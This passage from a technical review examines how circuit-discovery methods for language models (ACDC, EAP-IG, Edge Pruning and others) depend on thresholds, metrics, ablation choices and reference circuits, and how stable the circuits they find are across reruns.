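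Each circuit in a sweep has a true-positive rate, the share of reference edges it contains, and a false-positive rate, the share of all other edges it contains. Plotting the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every value of the setting gives a ROC curve. The area under the curve is 1 if the method separates the two groups of edges perfectly, and about 0.5 if it selects edges at random.

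ACDC's areas depended heavily on the metric it used to test edges and on the ablation:

| Task | KL divergence, corrupted activations | Task metric, corrupted activations | KL divergence, zero ablation | Task metric, zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.906 | 0.929 |
| Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.701 | 0.491 |
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.539 | 0.447 |
| Tracr xproportion | – | 0.679 | – | 1.000 |
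| Tracr reverse | – | 0.200 | – | 1.000 |

For example, the task metric is the logit difference for IOI and the distance from the correct output for the Tracr programs, where KL divergence doesn't apply.

With KL divergence and corrupted activations, ACDC had the largest area under the curve of the three methods on all three language tasks. With the task metric, HISP had a larger area than ACDC on IOI (0.836 versus 0.589). Conmy and colleagues conclude that the algorithms are "very sensitive to hyperparameter and metric choice".

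A method can score an area below 0.5 without doing worse than guessing. Conmy's group joined the measured points with pessimistic steps, assuming no gain in true positives until the next point. With only one intermediate setting, random guessing would then score at most 0.25. The area therefore depends partly on how finely the researchers swept the setting.

### A cutoff that changes the mechanism

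In ACDC's sweep with KL divergence, the IOI circuit's negative heads, which lower the model's score for the correct name, appeared only at very small values of the threshold τ. At τ = 0.0575, the recovered circuit had nine attention heads, all in the 26-head reference circuit and none of them negative. At τ = 0.00398, it had 443 edges and included negative heads 10.7 and 11.10 (layer 10, head 7 and layer 11, head 10), along with several heads not in the reference.

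From the first circuit, a reader would conclude that GPT-2 small finds the right name and promotes it, but the second shows that the model also has heads that suppress the right name. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the first run didn't split heads into query, key and value inputs. But Conmy and colleagues report the same pattern for their IOI runs in general.

With logit difference as the metric, ACDC found no negative heads at any threshold τ. These heads are part of the mechanism, but they lower the logit difference, so removing them looks like an improvement whatever the threshold.

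On the docstring task, the cutoff mattered less, and lowering it mostly added detail. Five heads from the hand-found circuit appeared at both τ = 0.095 and τ = 0.005, although the circuit at the lower value is over seven times as large. Head 1.2 appeared only at τ = 0.005, and the researchers who analysed this model by hand had already described it as supporting but non-essential.

### Planted circuits

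The Tracr results look like the best case for robustness. Conmy and colleagues report that, with zero ablation, ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly at any τ > 0. This presumably covers only the thresholds they tried, since a τ larger than the greatest possible error would delete every edge, but within that range the cutoff hardly mattered.

That robustness probably comes from how Tracr builds its models. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most of the weights and activations in a Tracr transformer are zero. Replacing an unused edge's signal with zero changes nothing, so even a tiny τ removes the edge. Tracr models have none of the weak edges that cluster near the cutoff in trained models.

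With corrupted activations, the same algorithm did poorly on the same two models. One difficulty is that the clean and corrupted inputs share their positions, so patching can't reveal a component that depends only on position. Conmy's group had to randomise position information in the corrupted inputs to recover any such components. Zero ablation doesn't always help either, since it lowered ACDC's area on IOI from 0.869 to 0.539.

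Edge Pruning, the mask-training method, also recovered both Tracr circuits exactly with zero ablation, but Bhaskar and colleagues used different settings for each program. They set an edge-sparsity target of 0.92 and trained for 720 steps for xproportion, and used a target of 1.02 and 6,000 steps for the list-reversing program. They describe the second program as tricky to tune because it was easy to apply too much or too little pressure towards sparsity. The result shows that some setting recovers the right circuit, but not that a user who didn't already know the circuit would have picked that setting.

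*InterpBench* makes the test more realistic by using models whose weights look much more like those of a normally trained model than Tracr's do. To build each model, Gupta and colleagues take a known program, assign each of its steps to a component of an ordinary transformer, and train the transformer to follow the program. During training, they swap activations between inputs in both the program and the network, and penalise the network if its output doesn't change as the program's does. They also swap the activations of unassigned components and penalise any change in the output. The collection has 86 models, and the 2024 comparison used 16 of them.

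On these 16 models, Gupta and colleagues swept ACDC's τ and Subnetwork Probing's λ and computed areas for edges. ACDC beat the version of Subnetwork Probing that masks components (p ≈ 0.0004). The effect size of 0.742 means that a randomly chosen ACDC score would beat a randomly chosen one from Subnetwork Probing about 74% of the time. ACDC also beat plain EAP but did not differ significantly from EAP-IG. Gupta and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks, but 16 models may be too few to detect a modest difference. They also found that gradients in the trained models were very small, which may put some gradient-based methods at a disadvantage specific to these models.

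Even when a circuit is planted in a model, which components matter depends on the ablation. When Gupta et al. swapped activations between inputs, as in training, components outside the planted circuits had almost no effect on the output. Under zero ablation, some of them had large effects. In one model, ablating the median component outside the circuit changed the output 75% of the time. In another, ablating the components inside the circuit had no effect. A method that uses zero ablation could therefore score lower for reporting real effects.

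The planted edges are less certain than the planted components. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) converted *InterpBench* circuits into lists of edges and found that copying the listed edges can leave out signals that the original component-level test keeps. The paper therefore kept every outgoing edge of each planted component. Some edges counted as false positives in the 2024 areas under the curve may be working edges.

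### A control with no circuit to find

A method that can find a circuit for any behaviour in any network provides no evidence about the network. Conmy and colleagues tested for this with reset networks. They took a two-layer model that continues repeated sequences and shuffled the weights inside its attention heads, which destroys the behaviour but keeps general properties such as the average size of the activations. They then ran each method on the shuffled network across its range of settings, searching for subgraphs that reproduced the original model's predictions.

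All three methods matched the original predictions much better in the trained network than in the shuffled one, so their results reflect something the model has learned. But with zero ablation, HISP and Subnetwork Probing also improved the match somewhat in the shuffled network, and Subnetwork Probing did so to a lesser extent with corrupted activations. Conmy and colleagues take this as a sign that these two methods are somewhat more prone to finding circuits that don't exist. Researchers can use this control on any task because it needs no reference circuit. It can reveal that a setting fits noise, but not which of the cutoffs that pass is correct.

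### A claim of robustness

O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, report much less sensitivity to settings. Their method does not use patching. It trains a sparse autoencoder on attention head outputs from five normal task prompts and five corrupted ones. The autoencoder is a small network that describes each output using a few learned features. The method labels each output with its most active feature, then counts the labels that each head uses only on normal prompts. A softmax turns these counts into shares that add up to 1, and the circuit consists of the heads whose share exceeds a threshold θ.

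O'Neill and Bui trained 100 autoencoders with different numbers of features and different sparsity penalties. Across these settings, the area under the ROC curve did not drop significantly on IOI or the docstring task, and it dropped slightly on Greater-Than. Replacing the best settings for each task with one fixed set for all tasks lowered the area for their basic method from 0.854 to 0.853 on IOI and from 0.945 to 0.915 on the docstring task. For a variant that scores pairs of heads, the area fell further on Greater-Than, from 0.963 to 0.856.

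This is good evidence that the autoencoder's sparsity penalty has little effect on how the method ranks heads. The evidence on θ is weaker. The best thresholds were 6.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ for IOI, 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ for Greater-Than and 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ for the docstring task. If one head clearly has the highest count, its share is close to 1 and a head with d fewer labels has a share of about e⁻ᵈ, so these thresholds keep heads within about 35, 34 and 16 labels of the top head, respectively. The first two are nearly the same, as O'Neill and Bui say, but both come from GPT-2 small. The best threshold for the docstring task, which uses a different model, is far stricter.

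They also chose each θ to maximise agreement with the reference, which a user studying a new behaviour couldn't do. Even then, the circuits were much larger than the references, with 40 heads against 26 on IOI and 29 against 9 on Greater-Than, so at least 20 of the Greater-Than heads are outside the reference. The IOI circuit includes both negative heads that ACDC found only at very small τ.

The method's advantage over ACDC also depends on the metric. O'Neill and Bui's table of areas compares their method with ACDC runs that used task metrics such as logit difference. In Conmy's KL-divergence runs, ACDC's areas for finding components were 0.950 on docstring, 0.890 on Greater-Than and 0.880 on IOI, compared with O'Neill and Bui's tuned areas of 0.945, 0.821 and 0.854.

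### Errors in the references

Circuits found by hand are a weak standard for judging edges. The docstring reference has 37 edges. The original researchers thought these were the most important but had no software to test them. When Conmy's group tested the circuit, it gave the correct argument name a lower logit than a wrong one on average (a difference of −1.6, against 0.48 for the full model). ACDC's 258-edge circuit at τ = 0.005 came much closer to the full model, with a difference of 0.58. But at least 221 of its edges count as false positives because the reference has only 37. ACDC's area of 0.982 on this task therefore mostly measures agreement with edges that the original researchers chose without testing.

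Conmy and colleagues also made a judgement call in the Greater-Than reference. They kept only the connections from early MLP blocks to the queries of certain heads, because including every early connection to those queries would have more than doubled the circuit. For IOI, Gupta and colleagues measured how often patching each component changed GPT-2 small's answer on 10,000 prompts. Some heads outside the reference had larger effects than some inside it. Patching the first MLP block changed the answer 99.9% of the time, but the original IOI study had not examined MLP blocks.

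Some researchers still use these references to test whether a circuit is valid. *MechRL* (2026) trains a reinforcement-learning agent to find circuits and treats recovery of hand-found components as evidence that a circuit reflects the real mechanism. It also checks that a random subgraph of the same size fails, a useful test that doesn't depend on the reference.

### What the area hides

Even with a perfect reference, the area under the ROC curve would have a problem, because it averages over the cutoffs among which a user has to choose. It also gives most of its weight to circuits that nobody would report. The IOI reference has 1,041 edges, and more than 31,000 edges lie outside it. At a false-positive rate of 10%, a circuit contains over 3,100 wrong edges, so about three quarters of it is wrong even if it includes the whole reference. False-positive rates above 10% make up 90% of the curve's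 horizontal range. Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that circuits with more than 10% of the edges account for most of the points on their curves but probably matter little for circuit discovery.

The area under the curve is a poor guide to the result at a single threshold. Using the task metric and τ = 0.01585, ACDC found a 68-edge Greater-Than circuit. All 68 edges are among the 262 in the reference circuit, and they make up 26% of it, yet the area for ACDC with that metric was only 0.461.

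Without a reference circuit, a user would normally compare candidates by faithfulness. Geng and colleagues tested whether this picks the better circuit, using ten *InterpBench* models and four hand-analysed tasks. They made alternatives of the same size as each reference by swapping some of its components or edges for others. For each circuit, they then compared faithfulness, measured by KL divergence on one set of prompts, with how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model on another set. The second measure always used activations from other prompts as replacements.

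When faithfulness used the same kind of replacement, it ranked the circuit with worse agreement higher in 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs of altered circuits on the hand-analysed tasks, and in 0.7% to 16.3% on *InterpBench*. Some disagreement between the two measures is normal, and many of the losses in agreement were small. With zero ablation, faithfulness ranked the worse circuit higher in 53.4% of pairs on Greater-Than. On one *InterpBench* model, it ranked an altered circuit above the planted one in 71.7% of pairs, and in those cases the altered circuit agreed with the model 61 percentage points less often on average.

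Geng's group found the same problem in circuits from EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and an edge-based version of Subnetwork Probing. On the four hand-analysed tasks, faithfulness with ordinary replacement ranked the worse of two equally sized circuits higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. A user who tries several settings and keeps the most faithful circuit will therefore sometimes discard a better one of the same size.

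## Faithfulness measured across circuit sizes

Most behaviours have no reference circuit that was found by hand or planted in the network. For these behaviours, researchers usually run a discovery method at many settings, measure the faithfulness of each circuit, and plot faithfulness against the number of edges kept. The plot shows how much faithfulness the extra edges add, but researchers still have to choose a circuit size.

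### Reading the curve

On a rescaled measure like that of Hanna and colleagues, faithfulness is 0 for the empty circuit and 1 for the full network, but it doesn't have to rise steadily in between. If the edges that help the right answer enter the circuit before the edges that work against that answer, faithfulness rises above 1 and then comes back down.

An elbow in the faithfulness curve, where a steep climb turns flat, would be a reason to choose a particular circuit size. Suppose faithfulness reaches 0.95 at 300 edges and only 0.96 at 3,000. Circuits in that range are about equally faithful, so the smallest is a natural choice. The elbow supports the claim that 300 edges are enough to pass this test, but it doesn't show that the model doesn't use the other 2,700, which may include backups or edges whose effects cancel out.

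Many smooth curves also look as if they have an elbow. Suppose a circuit with n edges has a faithfulness of n/(n + 100), so that 100 edges recover half of the behaviour and 900 recover nine tenths. One common definition puts the elbow where the curve is furthest above the straight line between its two ends. If the plot runs from 0 to N edges, that point is at

n = √(100(N + 100)) − 100.

The elbow of the faithfulness curve depends on how many edges the plot covers, even when the circuits are the same. If the plot stops at 1,000 edges, the elbow is at 232 edges, with a faithfulness of 0.70. If it covers all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small, the elbow is at 1,705 edges, with a faithfulness of 0.94. A fixed faithfulness target avoids this problem but is just as arbitrary on a smooth curve. Here a target of 0.85 requires 567 edges and a target of 0.90 requires 900.

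### Edge Pruning against ACDC and EAP

In 2024, Bhaskar and colleagues plotted curves of this kind for Edge Pruning, ACDC and EAP on GPT-2 small. They used Greater-Than and a gendered-pronoun task, along with two versions of IOI, one with a single sentence template and one with 30. Unlike in most earlier work, they searched for circuits on one set of prompts and tested them on another.

On the 30-template version of IOI, the methods were also compared at 96.6% sparsity, which leaves about 1,100 edges. The table gives each circuit's KL divergence from the full model, so lower is better.

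| Method | 200 prompts | 400 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 0.88 | too slow to run |
| EAP | 3.47 | 3.66 | 3.78 |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

If the model is certain of the right name, a circuit that splits its probability evenly between the two names has a divergence of 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. By that standard, ACDC's circuits were worse than an even split, and EAP's were far worse.

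Edge Pruning's circuit at 98.8% sparsity was as faithful as ACDC's at 96.8%, which had 2.65 times as many edges (roughly 1,040 compared with 390).

Whether ACDC or EAP did better depended on the task and the circuit size. ACDC was clearly more faithful on IOI at 96.6% sparsity, but on Greater-Than, EAP lost less faithfulness as the circuits shrank and was still reasonably faithful at 99.5%. On single-template IOI and the pronoun task, Edge Pruning had no clear lead at low sparsity and a slight lead at high sparsity. The ranking of methods can therefore change with the circuit size at which they are compared.

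Edge Pruning trains on KL divergence, so it has an advantage on tests that use KL. That advantage probably doesn't explain the whole result, because Edge Pruning's circuits also did better on logit difference and, for Greater-Than, probability difference.

### The MIB benchmark

*MIB* compares methods across all sizes at once. It rescales the logit difference in the same way as Hanna and colleagues to get a circuit's faithfulness, f. It then computes two areas, where C_k is the circuit that keeps a share k of the edges:

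CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk
CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve. Higher is better, and it suits a search for components that help the model do the task. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1. Lower is better, and it suits a search for everything that affects the behaviour, including components that work against the right answer. The benchmark measures faithfulness at ten sizes (0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges) and joins the points with straight lines. A node counts as all of its outgoing edges, so circuits built from whole nodes have high edge counts.

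Random circuits have a faithfulness near 0 at sizes up to 50%, and the full network has a faithfulness of 1. The straight line between the points at 50% and 100% adds 0.25 to the area under the curve (CPR) and leaves an area of about 0.75 between the curve and 1 (CMD). The random baselines in *MIB* have CMDs of 0.68 to 0.75.

Among the original baselines, EAP-IG did best on average. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a competition on the benchmark's private test data, in which entries ranked differently on the two metrics. The entry by Nikankin's group, which changed how edges are selected, was especially strong on CMD. An entry that averaged the scores of four discovery methods had the best CPR.

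*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) introduces the method that currently leads the official leaderboard, with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. At each training step, the method draws a random edge budget, softly keeps the highest-scoring components within that budget, and adjusts the scores to increase the logit difference. The result is a single ranking of components from which a user can cut a circuit of any size.

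These are CPR scores. A method whose circuits matched the model exactly at every size would score 1, well below the runner-up. A score of 5.6 means the circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the model does. The training also averages logit difference over budgets drawn evenly from the whole range, which is close to what CPR measures. The result is impressive as optimisation, but it is weak evidence that the circuits describe what the model does. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) point out this overshoot on IOI with GPT-2 small. Their method, which scores sets of components together, beat the leader's published circuits on CMD.

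The two metrics may not describe the same circuits. In the results from Arad and colleagues, EAP-IG has a CPR of 1.85 and a CMD of 0.03 on IOI with GPT-2 small. A single family of circuits with that CPR would have a CMD of at least 0.85, because the average distance from 1 can't be smaller than the distance of the average from 1. The mismatch arises because the evaluation selects edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD, a procedure described in *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026).

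Selecting by absolute score also has a drawback. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) notes that a method that correctly identifies strong negative components will include them, which can lower faithfulness and worsen the method's CMD.

### What integration hides

Averaging faithfulness over circuit sizes stops any single cutoff from deciding the ranking, but the ranking then depends on how much weight each size gets. The weights follow from the choice of ten sizes and from joining the measurements at those sizes with straight lines. The table compares these weights with those the same sizes would get on a logarithmic axis.

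| Share of edges kept | Weight on a linear axis | Weight on a logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 2% (five sizes) | 3% | 50% |
| 5% and 10% | 12% | 22% |
| 20% | 20% | 12% |
| 50% | 40% | 12% |
| 100% | 25% | 5% |

Most published circuits are in the first row. Suppose a method recovers nothing at 2% of the edges or below and matches the model perfectly from 5% upwards. Its CMD would be 0.034, about the same as EAP-IG's score on IOI with GPT-2 small. A method can therefore have a CMD of 0.03 and still fail completely at every circuit size a person could interpret. On that task, eight methods in the shared-task results score either 0.02 or 0.03, so the metric barely separates them.

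Arora and colleagues criticise CPR for the same reason, even though their method scores best on it. They propose compactness, which is the share of prompts where the circuit ranks the right answer above the wrong one, averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic axis. Because each prompt counts only as right or wrong, overshoot does not raise the score. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also average on a logarithmic axis. For subject–verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B, they show two faithfulness curves, one that rises early and one that rises late and overshoots. The late curve scores better on both CPR and CMD, while the early curve scores better on their measure.

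A logarithmic axis seems better suited to circuits, but it can't start at zero, so someone has to choose an arbitrary smallest size. Starting at a smaller size gives tiny circuits even more weight.

Vaidyanathan's group also introduces a measure of how specific a circuit is to its task. They ablate the circuit itself, here a set of attention heads, and call the share of task performance this destroys "kill". Subtracting the average damage the same ablation does to other tasks gives "net". Net is zero when no heads are ablated, and zero again when all of them are, because performance on every task is then fully destroyed. If the circuit is at all specific to its task, net peaks somewhere in between, and that peak would be a less arbitrary cutoff than a point on a smooth faithfulness curve. The peak still depends on the comparison tasks, and may shift or shrink if one of them shares heads with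 the target task.

### Choosing τ for the Pythia models

Bayat Makou and colleagues had to choose a single τ for each of five Pythia models, a series of open language models that here range from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In their main task, a prompt contains a string of unrelated words and later repeats part of it, and the model has to copy the word that came next the first time. Nobody had a reference circuit for this task, so they used the following procedure:

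1. Run ACDC at 11 values of τ, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁶.
2. Keep the values on the Pareto frontier, meaning those for which no other value gives both a smaller circuit and a lower KL divergence.
3. Keep only circuits that retain at least 80% of the model's accuracy, have a KL divergence below 0.5, and fall within a size range expected for that model.
4. Have a person choose one of the remaining values.

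The table shows the chosen circuits and the sizes at the neighbouring values of τ.

| Model | Chosen τ | Edges at next lower τ | Edges at chosen τ | Edges at next higher τ | KL divergence | Accuracy retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.00158 | 590 | 436 | 295 | 0.238 | 85.0% |
| 160M | 0.00063 | 2,138 | 1,396 | 904 | 0.284 | 96.3% |
| 410M | 0.00025 | 5,949 | 3,444 | 2,073 | 0.285 | 96.8% |
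| 1B | 0.00158 | 1,425 | 939 | 551 | 0.485 | 94.1% |
| 1.4B | 0.00063 | 3,770 | 2,097 | 1,197 | 0.499 | 94.1% |

This is more careful than most threshold selection, and the paper describes it openly. But if raising τ always makes the circuit smaller and less faithful, every value of τ is on the Pareto frontier, so the later steps determine which one is chosen.

The KL divergence limit of 0.5 may have determined which τ was chosen for the two largest models, whose circuits fall just below it. A limit of 0.45 would have ruled out both circuits, and the next lower τ gives 52% more edges for the 1B model and 80% more for the 1.4B model. When Bayat Makou's group ran ACDC at the chosen τ on all their datasets, the average divergence on test prompts exceeded the limit, at 0.52 for the 1B model and 0.56 for the 1.4B model.

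Circuit size also does not level off around the chosen values, since each step up in τ removes between 26% and 44% of the edges. Because the procedure screens for an expected size, the final size is partly an assumption. The 1.4B model's circuit contains 2.6% of the model's edges, but this is weak evidence about how compact the mechanism is.

This problem matters less for the study's main comparison, between circuits found on common and rare words. Within each model, the comparison uses the same τ for every set of words, and changing τ to neighbouring values changed how well circuits transferred between sets by at most 5.5 percentage points.

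With as few edges as ACDC's circuits, EAP-IG, the best baseline in *MIB*, reached only 2% to 15% accuracy on the four larger models, while ACDC averaged 88% to 96%. EAP-IG needed two to five times as many edges to recover half of those models' accuracy. This may be partly because Bayat Makou's group took the top-scoring edges without making sure that they connected. Even so, a method with the best average across sizes can fail at the size a researcher wants to use.

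### Testing the selected edges or everything from their source

The height of a faithfulness curve also depends on whether the test keeps only the selected edges (edge-level evaluation) or every outgoing edge of their source nodes (source-level evaluation). In GPT-2 small, a head in the first layer has 409 outgoing edges, so selecting one of them can add 408 others to a source-level test.

Bayat Makou and colleagues measured the difference on the edges shared by a model's circuits across all their sets of words. Depending on the model, this shared core had an accuracy of between 12% and 62% at the edge level and between 51% and 99% at the source level. The gap was 22 percentage points for the smallest model and 85 for the largest.

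The 85-point figure applies to the shared core, which lacks edges that the full circuits need. The full circuits of the 1.4B model already average 88% at the edge level, so source-level evaluation could raise their accuracy by at most 12 points. The inflation is therefore greatest for incomplete circuits, which are the ones a faithfulness test should reject. When faithfulness is plotted against the number of selected edges, source-level evaluation makes the curve rise too early, so a researcher aiming for 85% faithfulness would select too few edges. The *MIB* size count avoids this problem when a method selects whole nodes, because it counts all of their outgoing edges.

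### How the ablation changes the score

Miller and colleagues list six choices in any ablation test of a circuit:

- how finely to divide the network (for example, into heads or neurons)
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths
- what value to put in place of the original activation
- whether to ablate every token position or only some
- whether to corrupt a clean run or restore a corrupted one
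- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

They compared seven published studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

In a re-test of the IOI circuit, its faithfulness score could fall below 0% or rise above 100%, depending on how the ablation was done. Ablating edges gave substantially higher scores than ablating nodes. Ablating every token position gave lower scores than ablating only the positions outside the circuit, and resample ablation tended to give lower scores than mean ablation. With mean ablation, averaging over more prompts gave a higher score.

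The faithfulness score also depends on the order of averaging. The original study averaged the logit differences over all prompts, then divided the circuit's average by the model's. Miller's group also computed the percentage for each prompt and then averaged the percentages, which gave much higher scores. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. The first method gives 3.5/4.1, or 85%. The second averages 75% and 500%, which gives 288%. Prompts on which the model's logit difference between the two names is near zero can dominate the second average, and some individual prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent.

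Changing the ablation can also change which circuit is correct. In the Tracr model for xproportion, one edge carries only information about position, so the circuit needs it under zero ablation but not under resample ablation, which leaves position intact. Conmy and colleagues had graded searches that used resample ablation against a reference based on zero ablation. When Miller's group matched the reference to the search and made all three methods work on edges, every method recovered both Tracr circuits perfectly. The poor scores with corrupted activations therefore came largely from the mismatch.

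Later work has found the same dependence at larger scale. *MIB* always tests circuits with activations from the corrupted prompt. On IOI with GPT-2 small, EAP has a CMD of 0.03 when it scores edges with these activations and 0.29 when it uses mean ablation. On a model with a planted IOI circuit, where the benchmark checks the edges directly, mean ablation does slightly better, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.78 against 0.73. So the large advantage of corrupted-prompt activations on CMD may come mostly from using the same ablation for the search and the test.

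Which kind of ablation is stricter varies between tasks. On IOI, mean ablation was more lenient than resample ablation, but Bayat Makou and colleagues found the reverse on their copying task. Under resample ablation, their circuits for the four larger models averaged 88% to 96% accuracy. Under mean ablation, no model's circuits exceeded 68%, and under zero ablation, the three largest models' circuits fell to near chance. A likely reason is that the clean and corrupted prompts in this task differ only in the repeated words. Resample ablation therefore leaves the earlier words intact, while mean ablation blends them with words from other prompts.

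An accuracy of 68% is less than 80% of what any of the four larger models achieves, so if the selection procedure had used mean ablation, none of their chosen circuits would have passed the accuracy filter, and the researchers would have needed a different τ. A cutoff chosen by faithfulness therefore depends on every choice made in measuring faithfulness, including the ablation, the metric, the order of averaging and the edges left intact.

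## Repeated discovery with settings and data varied

Another way to test a circuit is to repeat the whole discovery process with new prompts or different settings and count how many edges reappear. This requires no reference circuit or faithfulness target. But most studies of this kind change more than the cutoff, so two circuits can differ for several reasons at once.

### A circuit as a statistical estimate

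Méloux and colleagues treat a circuit as a statistical estimate, because the edge scores used to find it are averages over a sample of prompts. They distinguish variance, how much the circuit changes when only the prompts are resampled, from robustness, how little it changes when the researcher changes the method. Using more prompts should reduce the variance, but it can't resolve differences between the circuits that two methods find.

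Their experiments cover IOI, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B (a newer model from Meta with about a billion parameters) and its instruction-tuned version, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They score edges with EAP and its variants and select them with the greedy rule. They start with a budget of 30 edges and raise it until the selected edges connect the input to the output, up to a limit of 2,000. The search stops at the first connected circuit and has no faithfulness target, so many of the circuits are very small.

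Scores vary between samples partly because the true effects of edges vary between prompts. Méloux and colleagues measured this by patching edges exactly, one prompt at a time, in GPT-2 small. For each edge they computed the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of its effect divided by the size of its average effect. EAP's estimates had smaller averages than the exact effects but consistently higher coefficients of variation, so the approximation adds to the instability already present in exact patching.

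How much this noise changes the circuit depends on where the cutoff falls. If an edge's coefficient of variation is c, its average score over n prompts has a standard error of c/√n times its true score. In the earlier example, the edges had scores of 0.90, 0.40, 0.11, 0.09 and 0.01. If c is 2 for every edge, the 0.11 edge has a standard error of 0.022 with 100 prompts. At a cutoff of 0.10, its inclusion frequency, the share of discovery runs that select it, is about 68%.

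The reasoning behind the chance level also gives the expected overlap between two independent runs. If f is an edge's inclusion frequency, the Jaccard index is roughly

Σf² / Σ(2f − f²),

where both sums run over all edges. For the five-edge example, this gives:

| Cutoff | Prompts per run | Inclusion frequency, 0.11 edge | Inclusion frequency, 0.09 edge | Approximate Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
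| 0.10 | 100 | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| 0.10 | 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.93 |
| 0.20 | 100 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 |

Using ten times as many prompts raises the overlap between reruns from 0.75 to 0.93. Moving the cutoff into the gap in scores between 0.11 and 0.40 raises it to 0.99 without extra data. Low overlap can therefore come from noisy scores, a cutoff placed where many scores are close together, or both.

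### Resampling the prompts

Méloux and colleagues varied the prompts in three ways. The first, bootstrapping, samples a new dataset from the original with replacement, so some prompts appear several times and others not at all. The second generates new datasets from the same templates, and the third paraphrases the prompts. The table gives the average Jaccard index between EAP-IG circuits from different runs.

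| Model | Task | Bootstrap | Fresh datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | IOI | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| GPT-2 small | Subject–verb agreement | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B | IOI | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Greater-Than | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Subject–verb agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | IOI | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Greater-Than | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
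| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Subject–verb agreement | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| Average | | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

The study's bootstrap average of 0.561 combines very different cases. It includes a perfect score for GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement, where the circuit has only one edge. Without that score, the average is 0.50. On IOI, GPT-2 small's circuit has about 20 edges, so an index of 0.67 means that two runs share about 16 of them. The indices for GPT-2 small also cluster around several values, and Méloux and colleagues take this as a sign that the search settles on a few distinct circuits.

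They conclude that EAP-IG is highly sensitive to the sample of prompts. The gap between the first two columns makes this harder to accept as it stands. A bootstrap sample is meant to imitate a fresh sample, so the two methods should give similar overlap if the datasets have the same size and source. The IOI datasets probably came from different sources, since the study used both a dataset from Hanna and colleagues and a prompt generator from Wang and colleagues. Llama-3.2-1B's IOI circuits disagreed with the model on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap runs but only 15% in the fresh-dataset runs. Part of the gap may therefore arise because EAP-IG works badly on one of the datasets. This doesn't explain the result on Greater-Than, where the error rates are similar (21% and 24%) but the overlap still differs a lot.

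### Changing the scoring method and the ablation

To test robustness, Méloux and colleagues kept the prompts fixed and varied the method's scoring formula, its way of combining an edge's scores (sum or median), and its ablation. "EAP-IG (activations)" blends clean and corrupted activations inside the network instead of the inputs, and "clean-corrupted" uses gradients only from the two ends of the path. For each task, one of the seven circuits serves as the median, and the table gives each circuit's Jaccard index with it for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

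| Scoring, aggregation, ablation | Greater-Than: edges | Greater-Than: Jaccard | IOI: edges | IOI: Jaccard | Agreement: edges | Agreement: Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP, sum, corrupted prompt | 23 | 0.417 | 3 | 0.286 | 18 | 0.536 |
| EAP-IG (activations), sum, corrupted prompt | 17 | 0.098 | 12 | 0.125 | 24 | 0.531 |
| EAP-IG, median, corrupted prompt | 10 | 0.086 | 6 | 1.000 | 21 | 0.840 |
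| EAP-IG, sum, mean | 28 | 1.000 | 7 | 0.182 | 24 | 0.960 |
| EAP-IG, sum, mean at each position | 33 | 0.298 | 6 | 1.000 | 22 | 0.808 |
| EAP-IG, sum, corrupted prompt | 16 | 0.571 | 7 | 0.182 | 25 | 1.000 |
| Clean-corrupted, sum, corrupted prompt | 16 | 0.419 | 9 | 0.071 | 16 | 0.577 |

The figure of 0.086 on Greater-Than compares a circuit of 10 edges with one of 28. Even if the larger circuit had contained the smaller one, the index would only have been 0.36. The sizes and the index imply that the circuits share 3 edges, so 7 of the smaller circuit's 10 edges are missing from the larger one. The low index therefore reflects a difference in which edges were selected, as well as a difference in size.

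Other low figures in the study mostly occur because one circuit contains all of the other's edges and adds more. On Greater-Than, the 16-edge circuit from EAP-IG with corrupted-prompt ablation has an index of 0.571 with the 28-edge median. This equals 16/28, so the median contains all 16 edges. The difference in size is more extreme in the same experiment on IOI with the untuned Llama-3.2-1B, where the clean-corrupted method gave a 448-edge circuit. Its index with the 7-edge median is 0.016, or 7/448, so it contains every edge of the median.

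When circuits are small, a single shared edge can also change the index a lot. On IOI, the 7-edge circuits share 2 edges with the 6-edge median, which gives an index of 0.18. One more shared edge would raise it to 0.30.

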